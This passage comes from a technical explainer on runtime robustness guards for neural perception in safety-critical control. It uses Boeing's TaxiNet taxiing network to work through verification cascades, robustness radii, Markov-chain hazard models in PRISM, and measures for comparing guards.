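| Driver alertness | 0.15 | 42.19% | 45.68% | 10.9% | 1.23% |

Inputs that pass the Lipschitz test are robust and skip the two slower stages, and the search settles most of the others without the solver. For digits with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, only 77 of the 10,000 images reached the solver, Marabou. The share was highest in the last row of the table, at about one input in eight.

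Marabou handles only linear constraints, so it cannot describe an $\ell_2$ ball. The researchers instead ran it on a box inside the ball and a larger box around it. Any counterexample in the inner box also lies in the ball, and a proof for the outer box covers the whole ball. A few inputs stayed undecided because the runs produced neither.

The exact stage is meant to prevent needless alarms. Without it, a cautious guard would have to reject every input that the first two stages left open, including robust ones like (1, 0). This reasoning is sound, but the experiments offer little evidence that the stage matters much. Marabou nearly always found a counterexample. It proved robustness for only 0.02% of the driver inputs at the smaller $\varepsilon$, or about two of 11,819, and for none in the other three rows. Even if every undecided input was robust, rejecting everything the first two stages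 left open would have added needless alarms on at most 1.4% of inputs. This is probably because GloRo training makes the Lipschitz test unusually good at recognising robust inputs. On a network with looser bounds, an exact stage could prevent more needless alarms, but it would also have to check more inputs.

Mangal and Păsăreanu report how often each stage ran, but not how long it took. A control loop needs an answer before the next command is due, so a low average time is not enough. A working guard would need to limit the solver's time and treat an unfinished proof as a failed check.

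### Why several networks cannot share certificates

A cascade of networks is easy to confuse with a cascade of checkers, but it is unsafe. Each network has its own robustness certifier. The system tries the networks in a fixed order and uses the first certified answer. Researchers had reported that this raised the share of certified answers.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that the combined certificate can be false even when each network's own certificate is true. Suppose the system tries network A first, gets no certificate for an image, and then tries network B, which gets a certificate for the answer "left". The system answers "left" and declares it robust. If the image changes very slightly, network A may get a certificate for the answer "right", and the system then answers "right". Both networks' certificates are still true,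 because the system's answer changed only when it switched from B to A.

An attack built on this idea worked on real cascades. In the worst case, it found a successful alteration for 88% of the images that the system had classified correctly and certified. One cascade classified 97% of its test images correctly and certified them as robust, but it classified only 11% correctly under attack. As a safer alternative, Mangal and colleagues describe a weighted vote between networks, with a certificate that they prove sound.

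Running several verifiers on one network avoids the problem, because every proof is about the same function and any one proof is enough. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) tried a fast, crude verifier before a slow, precise one. On a digit network, this cut total verification time from 156 to 72 minutes. It also raised the share of certified images from 22% to 36%, because the slow verifier sometimes failed to finish on images that the fast one could handle.

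### From "robust here" to "probably right here"

Local robustness does not depend on whether the network's answer is correct. A network that output "centre" for every picture of a taxiway would be perfectly robust but often wrong. Less extreme networks can also be robust and wrong, for instance when a skid mark looks so much like a centre line that no small change to the picture would alter the answer.

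Robustness checks also inevitably reject some correct outputs. Any network that gives more than one answer has boundaries between its classes, and it cannot be robust at inputs next to a boundary, however accurate it is. This is a particular problem when the classes are bands of a continuous quantity, as in the TaxiNet safety model. An aircraft drifting from the "centre" band into the "near left" band passes through positions where the right answer changes within centimetres, so correct outputs there are likely to fail the check.

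The choice of $\varepsilon$ determines how many correct outputs fail the check. In the cascade experiment with $\varepsilon = 1.58$, the check correctly flagged the network as not robust on 55% of the digits. If the network read 90% of the digits correctly, a modest score for this task, then at least four in five of those rejected outputs were right. An exact solver cannot prevent these false alarms, because it removes only errors about robustness, and whether a guard's alarm is false depends mostly on whether the output was correct.

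The inference from robustness to correctness is therefore statistical and needs evidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) provided an early test in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*. They measured the robustness radius, the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the network is still robust at a given input. They found it by binary search, using a verifier to check whether the network is robust at each midpoint. They compared correctly classified images, misclassified images and adversarial examples made by four attacks, with 100 images of each kind in the main experiments. The table gives average radii for the first ten images of each kind, measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm with a fast verifier that may underestimate the radius.

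| Kind of input | Small digit network | Convolutional digit network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 0.0227 | 0.0175 | 0.0017 |
| Misclassified | 0.0056 | 0.0064 | 0.0009 |
| FGSM attack, step 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.0055 | 0.0017 |
| FGSM attack, step 0.05 | 0.0066 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| C&W attack | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0003 |
| HopSkipJump attack | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |

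On digits, correct outputs had radii about three to four times as large as wrong ones. The two strongest attacks, C&W and HopSkipJump, left the smallest radii. They search for the smallest alteration that changes the network's output, so their results lie just across a boundary. FGSM takes one step of a fixed size and can land further inside the wrong class. On the CIFAR-10 network, which was only 74% accurate, the radii for FGSM were almost indistinguishable from those of correct outputs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the guard could deliberately aim for large radii.

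The guard rejected every image whose radius fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, it caught 75% of the natural errors on the convolutional digit network and rejected 3% of the correct outputs. With a threshold of 0.016, it caught all the errors but rejected 24% of the correct outputs.

These rates make the guard look more useful than it would be in practice, because the network was already right 98.6% of the time. Out of 10,000 ordinary images, the network would make about 138 errors. The guard with the 0.01 threshold would reject about 104 of these errors along with 296 correct outputs, so roughly three in four alarms would be false. The error rate among accepted images would still fall from 1.4% to about 0.4%, which could justify the extra stops if an error is dangerous and taking another picture is easy.

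*RAT* (2025) supports the link on a wider range of networks. It found smaller radii for misclassified inputs across different architectures and datasets, and the radius outperformed other common measures of confidence on many benchmarks. The link is still only a tendency, so developers have to measure it on the network they intend to guard.

### Speed and network size

In 2020, exact verification was far too slow for a moving vehicle. On a network of about 100 neurons, Liu and colleagues' exact verifier took 11 seconds on average to give each answer, and computing a single radius takes several answers. The approximate verifier took about a quarter of a second. The radius it returned was at least 44% of the exact one, except on some inputs where it returned zero. For their convolutional network, they could not get exact radii even after several days.

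Exact tools have improved since then. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) computed the radius to within 0.001 for 1,000 handwritten digits. Its solver records combinations of neuron states that are impossible in a large ball. These are also impossible in every smaller ball inside it, so the solver need not examine them again.

Large networks are still hard to verify. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that exact verifiers take exponential time, while approximate ones lose too much precision in deep networks to prove much. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) work with a digit network of about 230,000 ReLU neurons, roughly two thousand times the size of the one from 2020. At that scale, verifiers routinely hit their time limits and return "unknown". They can still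 find counterexamples, which help developers, but a guard cannot use a counterexample to accept an input.

Developers who control the training can avoid the wait by training the network for the Lipschitz test. But they have to measure the guard again after each training run, because networks that differ only in their random starting point can differ greatly in how many inputs they certify, as the title of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* suggests.

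Another way to save time is to check robustness only on observed inputs, without proving it. The monitor in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) reports a violation if two inputs that have occurred were close together but received very different outputs. A network with many weak spots can pass this test as long as no input in operation exposes them. The monitor also cannot assess the first image of its kind, because there is no similar earlier image to compare it with.

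### Why TaxiNet needed something else

Păsăreanu and colleagues name three obstacles to using an existing check: TaxiNet's numerical outputs, the missing training data, and the network's ELU neurons.

The ordinary confidence check cannot be used on the numerical outputs, because there are no class scores to turn into probabilities and no temperature to adjust. The usual definition of robustness does not fit well either, since almost any change to the picture will move an estimate slightly. Developers could instead require the estimate to stay within the same band, or to move by less than a stated amount, but they would have to build that check themselves.

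ELU is an obstacle for exact solvers that rely on each neuron being linear in each of its states. Below zero, an ELU neuron follows an exponential curve, so fixing its state does not make the network linear. A Lipschitz test works with any activation function whose slope is bounded, and the slope of TaxiNet's ELU neurons never exceeds 1.

Without the training data, the researchers could not rely on a Lipschitz bound to certify TaxiNet's local robustness. An ordinary network's Lipschitz bound is usually too large to certify anything, and lowering it requires retraining. The researchers had a finished network and a set of labelled test images, which were enough to mine rules from neuron values but not to retrain TaxiNet.

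## Putting the network and its guard into a model of the system

TaxiNet is a few percentage points more accurate on the images its guard accepts, but this does not show how much safer the guard makes the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore modelled the whole taxiing system as a Markov chain, with and without the guard, and compared the hazard probabilities.

### Replacing the camera and the network with a table

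The controller never sees the picture, only the network's report. The model can therefore leave out the pixels and the network's 24 layers, as long as it has the right probability for each report. The perception abstraction α supplies these probabilities. For a true state $s$ and a reported state $s_{est}$,

$$\alpha(s, s_{est}) = \Pr_{img \sim c(s)}\left[\,p(img) = s_{est}\,\right]$$

Here $c(s)$ is the probability distribution over images that the camera might take in state $s$, and $p(img)$ is the network's report for one image. The network always gives the same report for the same image, so all the uncertainty comes from which image the camera takes.

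The researchers estimated these probabilities from a confusion matrix, in the same way as for the cart. If $C[s, s_{est}]$ is the number of test images from state $s$ that the network reported as $s_{est}$, the estimate is

$$\alpha(s, s_{est}) \approx \frac{C[s, s_{est}]}{\sum_{s'} C[s, s']}$$

For the aircraft's heading, the 11,108 test images give this table:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
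|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

TaxiNet is much better at recognising an aircraft that points left than one that points right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may be the reason.

A second table, with five rows and five columns, does the same for position. Together the two tables have 34 entries, however large the network is. Developers usually make confusion matrices anyway when they evaluate a network, so this part of the model requires little extra work.

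### Adding the guard

The guard adds two things to the model. The first is the pass rate β, the probability that an image passes the check:

$$\beta = \Pr_{img \sim D}\left[\,check(p, img) = true\,\right] \approx \frac{9{,}125}{11{,}108} = 0.821$$

$D$ mixes the images from all states, so β is one number for the whole system.

The second is a new version of α. The controller now receives reports only for images that passed, so the model needs the probability of each report given a pass:

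$$\alpha^{true}(s, s_{est}) = \Pr_{img \sim c(s)}\left[\,p(img) = s_{est} \mid check(p, img) = true\,\right]$$

To estimate it, the researchers removed the 1,983 rejected images from the test set and built the confusion matrix again:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,025 (72.7%) | 1,388 (25.1%) | 125 (2.3%) | 5,538 |
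| Left | 89 (4.5%) | 1,902 (95.5%) | 0 | 1,991 |
| Right | 512 (32.1%) | 76 (4.8%) | 1,008 (63.2%) | 1,596 |

Overall accuracy rises from 69.99% to 76% for heading and from 62.39% to 65.78% for position, but the changes differ greatly between rows. The row for an aircraft pointing left barely changes. In the row for an aircraft pointing right, the share of images misread as left falls by more than half.

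The published position table for accepted images contains an error. The counts in the row for an aircraft on the centre line are 2,984, 32 and 259, which add up to 3,275, but the table gives the row total as 3,185. The first count is probably a misprint for 2,894, which would fit the total, the row's published probability of 0.909 and the overall accuracy of 65.78%. Even with this correction, the five rows add up to 9,094 images instead of 9,125. The heading counts do add up, so calculations of how many errors the guard catches should use the heading table. Using the uncorrected position count would change the hazard probabilities only slightly, because it gives a row probability of 0.911 instead of 0.909.

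### Joining the controller and the aircraft

Because the controller treats near and far positions on the same side alike, nine rules cover all fifteen possible reports:

| Reported position | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | go straight | turn right | turn left |
| Left of the line | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Right of the line | turn left | go straight | turn left |

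The movement rules are simple. If the aircraft points straight, a turn changes its heading and moves it one band sideways. If it points to one side, going straight moves it one band further to that side, and turning back straightens it. Turning further to that side takes it past 35 degrees, which is a heading violation. Moving outwards from a far band takes it off the taxiway.

These rules and α determine the whole Markov chain. Let $g$ be the controller and $f$ the movement rule. The probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the total probability of all the reports $y$ that lead there:

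$$P(s, s') = \sum_{y\,:\,f(s,\,g(y)) = s'} \alpha(s, y)$$

The researchers wrote this Markov chain in the language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker that computes the probability of a stated event. The query for a heading violation is `P=? [F (he=-1)]`, where `he=-1` marks a heading beyond the limit and `F` means "eventually". A similar query covers leaving the taxiway.

PRISM finds all the states that the chain can reach and computes the probability from the transitions between them. The calculation is equivalent to working backwards from the end of the run. Let $v_n(s)$ be the probability of reaching the unsafe state within $n$ moves from $s$. With no moves left, $v_0(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. With more moves left, it is the average over the possible next states:

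$$v_n(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s, s')\, v_{n-1}(s')$$

The chain stops at an unsafe state, so an aircraft that has exceeded the heading limit cannot later count as leaving the taxiway. Adding the two probabilities therefore gives the total probability of reaching an unsafe state.

"Eventually" needs a time limit here because some sequence of misreadings leads from each safe state to an unsafe one, so a chain that ran forever would be certain to reach an unsafe state. The published code stops after $N-1$ moves, where the user sets the constant $N$. A short limit suits this aircraft because the modelled controller only steers from one waypoint to the next, and a separate planning layer sets the waypoints along the taxiway.

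### Two moves by hand

An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight cannot break the heading limit in one move, but it can in two. The paper does not work through this case. The figures here are a calculation from its published tables, using the rounded probabilities in the PRISM code, where $N = 3$ gives two moves. The calculation needs these position probabilities as well as the heading tables:

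| Guard | True position | Reported centre | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Centre | 0.842 | 0.010 | 0.148 |
| No | Near right | 0.339 | 0.001 | 0.660 |
| Yes | Centre | 0.909 | 0.010 | 0.081 |
| Yes | Near right | 0.369 | 0.001 | 0.630 |

Nearly all the danger comes from two wrong right turns in a row. On the first move, the controller turns right if the network reports "centre, pointing left", or if it reports a position left of the line with a heading of straight or left. Without the guard, the probability is

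$$0.842 \times 0.304 + 0.010 \times (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.2658$$

The aircraft is now near right and pointing right, and a second right turn breaks the limit. The same reports would cause it, but the probabilities now come from the rows for the new state:

$$0.339 \times 0.107 + 0.001 \times (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.0368$$

The product of the two is 0.0098. Two wrong left turns are also possible but add only about 0.000005, because when the aircraft is left of the line and pointing left, TaxiNet almost never makes an error that causes another left turn. The probability of a heading violation within two moves is therefore 0.98%.

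With the guard, the same two steps give

$$0.909 \times 0.250 + 0.010 \times (0.727 + 0.250) = 0.2370$$

$$0.369 \times 0.048 + 0.001 \times (0.320 + 0.048) = 0.0181$$

The product is 0.0043, or 0.43%. The route through two left turns has probability zero, because none of the accepted test images produced the reports required for that route.

### Why a six-point gain more than halves the hazard

Accuracy rose by six points, so the share of wrong headings fell by one fifth, from 30% to 24%. The hazard fell by 56%.

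Part of the difference arises because the probabilities of successive errors multiply. On the main route to a violation, the network gets the heading wrong on the first move, then both the position and the heading wrong on the second. If the guard had cut the probability of every heading error by a fifth and of every position error by about a tenth, in line with the averages, the hazard would have fallen to about 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 58%, of its original value.

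The rest comes from which errors the guard happened to catch. The first wrong turn became only 11% less likely, but the second became 51% less likely because the guard rejected 135 of the 211 images in which TaxiNet misread a right heading as left. Another error on the route became slightly more common. The network classified 36.9% of accepted near-right images as centred, up from 33.9%.

Average accuracy would not have revealed any of this. A second guard could have the same accuracy in every row but leave the share of right headings misread as left at 10.7%, reducing the share misread as straight instead. Heading accuracy would still be 76%, but the two-move hazard would be 0.94%, almost the same as with no guard.

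The benefit for this hazard therefore depends heavily on a few hundred images of an aircraft pointing right. If the mining and evaluation images overlap, the true reduction is probably smaller.

### Longer runs

Păsăreanu and colleagues plotted both hazards against the length of the run and found lower probabilities with the guard. Repeating the hand calculation for more moves, again with the published probabilities, gives these values:

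| Moves | Heading violation, no guard | Heading violation, guard | Off the taxiway, no guard | Off the taxiway, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98% | 0.43% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

After ten moves, the guard still halves the heading hazard, but it cuts the risk of leaving the taxiway by a smaller share, about 42%. By then, each further move adds about one percentage point to the heading hazard without the guard and half a point with it.

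In the model, more than 99% of the aircraft that leave the taxiway do so on the right. TaxiNet often reports a straight aircraft as pointing left, which makes the controller turn right. TaxiNet then often fails to detect that the aircraft is pointing right. More training images for right headings could therefore be especially valuable.

With the guard, the total hazard after ten moves is still about 9%, which would be unacceptable for a real aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues call the analysis "average-case". Boeing's system was at an early stage, and the company cared more about the trends than the exact probabilities. Boeing was retraining the network in response to the confusion matrices.

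PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway with the guard at $N = 30$. Confidence intervals for such probabilities take far longer to compute.

### Coarse states

Each band in the model covers 3.2 metres of position or about 23 degrees of heading. The model treats everything inside a band as the same state, which can make the estimated hazard too high or too low.

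Aircraft 4.9 metres and 7.9 metres from the centre line are both in the far band. In the model, one outward move takes either of them off the taxiway, which overstates the danger for the first. An aircraft at 4.7 metres is in the near band and needs two outward moves to leave the taxiway, however fast it is drifting. The model also uses one average error rate for the network in each band, although the rate can vary within a band.

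A braking experiment shows that coarse bands can cause serious problems. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that approached a stationary obstacle and braked when a neural network detected it. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The researchers divided the distance to the obstacle into bands and used 181,000 images to estimate the probability of detection in each band. They then built several models and checked whether the observed rate of safe runs fell within each model's predicted range.

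Models that used a single estimated probability per band, as the TaxiNet model does, missed the observed rate at every band width. Adding a margin for sampling error corrected this only when the bands were narrow. Cleaveland and colleagues then also allowed for change within a band. They fitted a smooth curve of detection probability against distance and widened each band's range by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest points in that band. With this change, the predictions contained the observed rate at every band width. They are safer but less precise, especially with wide bands.

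The model must also allow for uncertainty in how the vehicle moves between bands. The TaxiNet model sends the aircraft from each state to exactly one next state for a given command. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, instead compute all the bands a vehicle could reach from anywhere in its present band, and the model checker uses the worst of them. This avoids understating the danger from movement but can overstate it considerably.

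### Position and heading errors

The TaxiNet model treats the position and heading reports as independent and multiplies their probabilities. But both reports come from the same image, so one shadow or skid mark could make both wrong. The model also uses the same heading table wherever the aircraft is.

This assumption strongly affects the result for the two-move case, because the second wrong turn usually needs a position error and a heading error in the same image. The tables show how often each error occurs, but not how often they occur together. If the two errors never coincided, the hazard without the guard would be close to zero. If every dangerous heading error came with the dangerous position error, the hazard would be about 2.9%. The assumption puts the model's estimate between these limits, at 0.98%.

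Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and note that one joint table would be more precise. But a joint table has 225 entries, so the same images provide less data per entry on average. Watson and colleagues later built joint tables from the same Boeing images, one for bright images and one for dark ones. Their published extracts suggest that the separate tables made the system look more dangerous than it was.

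If an aircraft is on the centre line and pointing right, but the network reports "centre, pointing left", the controller turns it further right and breaks the heading limit. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives this error a probability of 9.0%. In the joint tables, it occurred for 24 of at least 557 images of this state, or at most 4.3%.

Some double errors are also harmless. In dark images of an aircraft that was near left and pointing straight, TaxiNet reported "centre, pointing left" 765 times. The controller then turns right, as it would with a correct report.

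The total hazard is also lower with joint tables. With joint tables and all images pooled, Watson and colleagues found a hazard of at most 31% over 40 steps, for an aircraft with at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight. Running the separate tables for 40 moves gives a little under 60%. The comparison is only fair if both models use the same controller and movement rules. The later paper adapts the earlier model but does not list all its rules, so some of the gap could come from other differences between the models.

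### Errors that persist

In the Markov chain, each new report depends only on the aircraft's present state, so a network that has just misread five images in a row is no more likely to misread the sixth. This assumption is doubtful for a camera that photographs the same stretch of taxiway in the same light.

Whether errors are independent depends on their cause. *The missing link*, a 2021 paper on safety cases for automated driving, gives two examples from a car judging the speed of an oncoming vehicle. Interference from rain or snow may spoil one frame but not the next, so errors can count as independent while the rain or snow is falling. If the other car's surface reflects badly, the problem recurs in every frame. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper on robot navigation, makes a similar distinction. When a robot fails to see an object it remembers, the method treats repeated misses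 from nearby viewpoints differently from misses from distinct ones.

Persistent errors are more dangerous when an accident requires several in a row. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) considers a car that repeatedly estimates its distance to an obstacle while it should be braking. If one estimate is too long, the next probably is too, so the paper describes independent errors as the most optimistic case. Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) support this. A car that often failed to detect the vehicle ahead could still avoid a collision if each gap in detection was short, so the average detection rate alone did not determine whether it crashed.

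Persistent conditions can raise or lower the hazard, depending on how many errors it takes to cause an accident. Suppose that a network makes a dangerous error on 2% of images in good light and 38% in bad light, and that the two kinds of light are equally common, so the average error rate is 20%. The probability of two errors in a row is 4% if the light changes at random between images and 7.2% if it stays the same throughout a run. But if a single error is enough for an accident, constant light is safer. The probability of at least one error in ten images is 89% with changing light and 59% with constant light, because constant light concentrates the errors in the bad runs and leaves most of the good runs free of them.

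Both effects are at work in TaxiNet, because a violation needs a sequence of errors but a long run offers many chances for one. Watson and colleagues compared hazards over 40 steps under different lighting, for an aircraft starting near the centre line as before:

| Lighting | Highest hazard probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random for each step | 30.7% |

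The heading accuracies for bright and dark images imply that about 57% of the test images are dark. If lighting stayed constant within each run and 57% of runs were dark, the average hazard would be about 33%. This is close to the 31% for random lighting, so the independence assumption has little effect on the average over this horizon. It causes much larger errors in predictions for individual runs, because 31% is ten times too high in bright light and much too low in the dark.

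These results do not include the guard, so they do not show whether it would still halve the heading hazard under constant lighting. They also cover only one lasting cause of error, and a stretch of worn paint or a dirty lens could make errors persist within the bright runs too. Newer methods still make the same assumption. Peper and colleagues replace each probability in α with a range, but their model still draws the environment independently at every step.

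### One pass rate for all states

The model uses a pass rate of 82.1% everywhere, but the heading table shows that the guard accepts 94.8% of images when the aircraft points left, 80.9% when it points right and 78.7% when it points straight.

Errors in the pass rate do not bias the hazard probabilities in the model, because taking another picture takes no time and the aircraft waits in the same state until an image passes. The pass rate affects only the number of repeated pictures and the probability of an abort. The model understates both when the aircraft points straight and overstates them when it points left. On a moving aircraft, each rejected picture would use up time and distance, so a low pass rate in a dangerous position could itself raise the hazard.

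## Measuring a guard and choosing between guards

The hazard probability depends on the controller and the vehicle as well as the guard, so computing it requires a model of the whole loop. Most comparisons of guards use simpler measures that need only a labelled test set. These measures are useful for ruling out bad guards, but the guard that scores best on them does not always make the system safest.

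### Five measures from four counts

For each test input, the network is right or wrong and the guard accepts or rejects, which gives four counts. Subtracting TaxiNet's heading table for accepted images from the table for all images leaves the images that the guard rejected:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 723 | 751 | 23 | 1,497 |
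| Left | 2 | 108 | 0 | 110 |
| Right | 232 | 135 | 9 | 376 |

The reported heading was correct in 840 of these 1,983 images and wrong in the other 1,143. Over the whole test set, TaxiNet got 7,775 headings right and 3,333 wrong. The usual measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Definition | TaxiNet guard, heading |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Accepted inputs ÷ all inputs | 9,125 ÷ 11,108 = 82.1% |
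| Coverage | Rejected errors ÷ all errors | 1,143 ÷ 3,333 = 34.3% |
| False alarm rate | Rejected correct outputs ÷ all correct outputs | 840 ÷ 7,775 = 10.8% |
| Precision of rejections | Rejected errors ÷ all rejections | 1,143 ÷ 1,983 = 57.6% |
| Accuracy after filtering | Accepted correct outputs ÷ accepted inputs | 6,935 ÷ 9,125 = 76.0% |

The guard catches about a third of the heading errors, and about two in five of the headings it rejects are correct. It catches about 25% of the position errors and rejects about 13% of the correct positions, allowing for the 31 images missing from the published table.

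This is only a partial measure of the guard, because its rules are meant to catch errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, not wrong bands. Some rejections counted here as false alarms are therefore correct by the rules' definition. The heading table also counts a rejection as a false alarm when the heading is right but the position is wrong.

The word "coverage" has more than one meaning in this field. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, note that research on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer, uses it for the share of inputs that the monitor accepts. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, mostly use it for the share that a monitor flags. The share of errors that a monitor catches is often called "recall".

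### How the measures limit one another

Let $e$ be the network's error rate without a guard, $c$ the coverage and $f$ the false alarm rate. The other three measures are then

$$\beta = 1 - e\,c - (1-e)\,f$$

$$\text{precision of rejections} = \frac{e\,c}{1-\beta}, \qquad \text{accuracy after filtering} = \frac{(1-e)(1-f)}{\beta}$$

A guard that rejects inputs at random catches errors and discards correct outputs at the same rate, so $c = f$ and accuracy stays the same. Accuracy rises only if $c$ is larger than $f$. Coverage therefore means little without the false alarm rate, since a guard that rejects everything has 100% coverage.

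The pass rate also limits the coverage. With 1,983 rejections, the TaxiNet guard could have caught at most 1,983 of the 3,333 heading errors, or 59%. Catching that many would have raised accuracy to 85%. Random rejections would have caught 18%. The guard actually caught 34%, about two fifths of the way from chance to the best possible result at that pass rate.

A guard's precision depends heavily on how often the network is wrong, as the guard for handwritten digits showed. If retraining cut TaxiNet's heading errors from 30% to 1% and the guard kept the same coverage and false alarm rate, about 97% of its rejections would be false alarms.

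### The same guard in different states

The overall figures hide large differences between headings:

| True heading | Pass rate | Coverage | False alarm rate | Precision of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 78.7% | 33.8% | 15.2% | 51.7% |
| Left | 94.8% | 2.2% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Right | 80.9% | 38.4% | 0.9% | 97.6% |

Nearly all of the guard's rejections are justified when the aircraft points right, but the guard does worse than chance when it points left, where it catches 2 of 91 errors and rejects 108 correct headings.

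Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that a separate pass rate for each state would make their safety model more precise. Using separate rates matters most for aborts. If checks fail independently, the calculated probability of ten failures in a row for a straight aircraft is nearly six times as high with its own pass rate as with the shared one.

Pass rates also vary with position, but not in a way that helps screen out errors. The guard accepts 83% of images in the far-left state, where TaxiNet reports the position correctly only a quarter of the time, and 78% on the centre line, where TaxiNet is most accurate. TaxiNet still reports the wrong position for 70% of the far-left images that pass.

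Other guards could have the opposite fault, rejecting inputs most often where an estimate matters most. TaxiNet's training runs mostly followed the centre line, so a monitor that rejects unfamiliar neuron patterns would probably reject many images from near the taxiway's edge. Those rejections might well be correct, but they would leave the controller without an estimate where a delay is most dangerous. An average pass rate would not show that the rejections were concentrated there.

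A guard has access to the heading the network reported, but not to the true heading. Sorting the rejections by reported heading shows where the false alarms come from. Of the 994 rejected images that TaxiNet reported as "left", 886 were errors, compared with only 234 of the 957 that it reported as "straight". A guard that acted on a failed check only when the reported heading was "left" would catch 27% of the heading errors with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. Accuracy after filtering would be 75.8%, almost the same as with the published guard, with half as many rejections.

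### Moving the threshold

Many checks produce a score, such as a confidence or a robustness radius, and developers choose the threshold for accepting an input. To compare thresholds, they sort the test inputs from most to least trusted, accept them in that order, and plot the error rate among the accepted inputs at each pass rate.

At a pass rate of 100%, the curve shows the network's ordinary error rate, $e$. A random guard's curve stays flat at that rate. A perfect guard rejects errors first, so its curve reaches zero once the pass rate falls to $1-e$. Real guards lie in between. A fixed list of rules like TaxiNet's gives a single point, here a 24% heading error rate at a pass rate of 82%. Developers could get more points by changing how much support a rule needs.

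Advani and colleagues drew such curves for VAD, a network that plans a car's path. They counted a plan as a failure if it strayed more than 2 metres on average from a human driver's path, or if it introduced a collision that the human's path avoided. Without a monitor, 31.4% of the plans failed. At a pass rate of 80%, the failure rate among the passed plans was 20.0% with a monitor that read the network's internal values, and 17.1% with one that used only the planned path, the driving command and the car's own motion. The second monitor came fairly close to a perfect one, which would have had a failure rate of 14.2%.

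Adding the internal values to the monitor's inputs did not improve it, and the pattern held for most other definitions of failure. TaxiNet's guard reads neuron values, so it would be worth comparing with a check that needs little computation and uses only TaxiNet's outputs and the aircraft's recent movement.

Researchers often reduce the trade-off to one number, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct output, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It covers every threshold, including those that would stop the machine constantly. If two guards' ROC curves cross, the one with the higher AUROC can be worse at the pass rate the system needs.

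A monitor can also achieve a high AUROC by recognising difficult situations instead of errors. On one task, Advani and colleagues tried to predict when VAD's planned direction would be more than 10 degrees off. Their best monitor had an AUROC of 0.925, but using only the driving command, such as "turn left", gave 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, where a guard would be most useful, every monitor was close to chance.

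A guard's score can also depend on whether it is judged on whole runs or individual states. The monitor in *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) scored 0.909 at telling failed robot runs from successful ones, but 0.788 on individual states. A guard has to act during the run, so the score on individual states is probably the better guide to its usefulness.

### Equal scores, unequal hazards

The invented cart on the narrow path shows why these measures are not enough to choose a guard. Its network misreads 10 of 100 pictures taken in the middle of the path, and each of these errors sends the cart to an edge. It also misreads 20 of 100 pictures taken at an edge, and each of these errors sends the cart off the path. Suppose three guards are available, none of which raises false alarms. As before, the cart takes a new picture after each rejection.

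| Guard | Errors caught | Coverage | Accuracy after filtering | Hazard in ten moves from the middle | Hazard in ten moves from an edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 85.0% | 15.6% | 31.2% |
| A | 8 in the middle | 27% | 88.5% | 3.8% | 22.7% |
| B | 8 at the edge | 27% | 88.5% | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| C | 12 at the edge | 40% | 90.4% | 7.3% | 15.0% |

Guards A and B have the same pass rate, coverage, false alarm rate and accuracy, but when the cart starts in the middle, the hazard with B is nearly three times as high. Guard C catches more errors than A and leaves the network more accurate, but its hazard from the middle is also higher than A's. Guard A does well there because it removes most of the errors that start the route to an accident, so the cart rarely reaches an edge. If the cart starts at an edge, that advantage is gone, and A has the highest hazard of the three.

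The best guard depends on where the cart starts, how often it visits each position and how many errors it takes to cause an accident. The system model includes all three factors, so it is a better guide than the intuition that a guard should catch errors at the edge, where each one causes an accident at once.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

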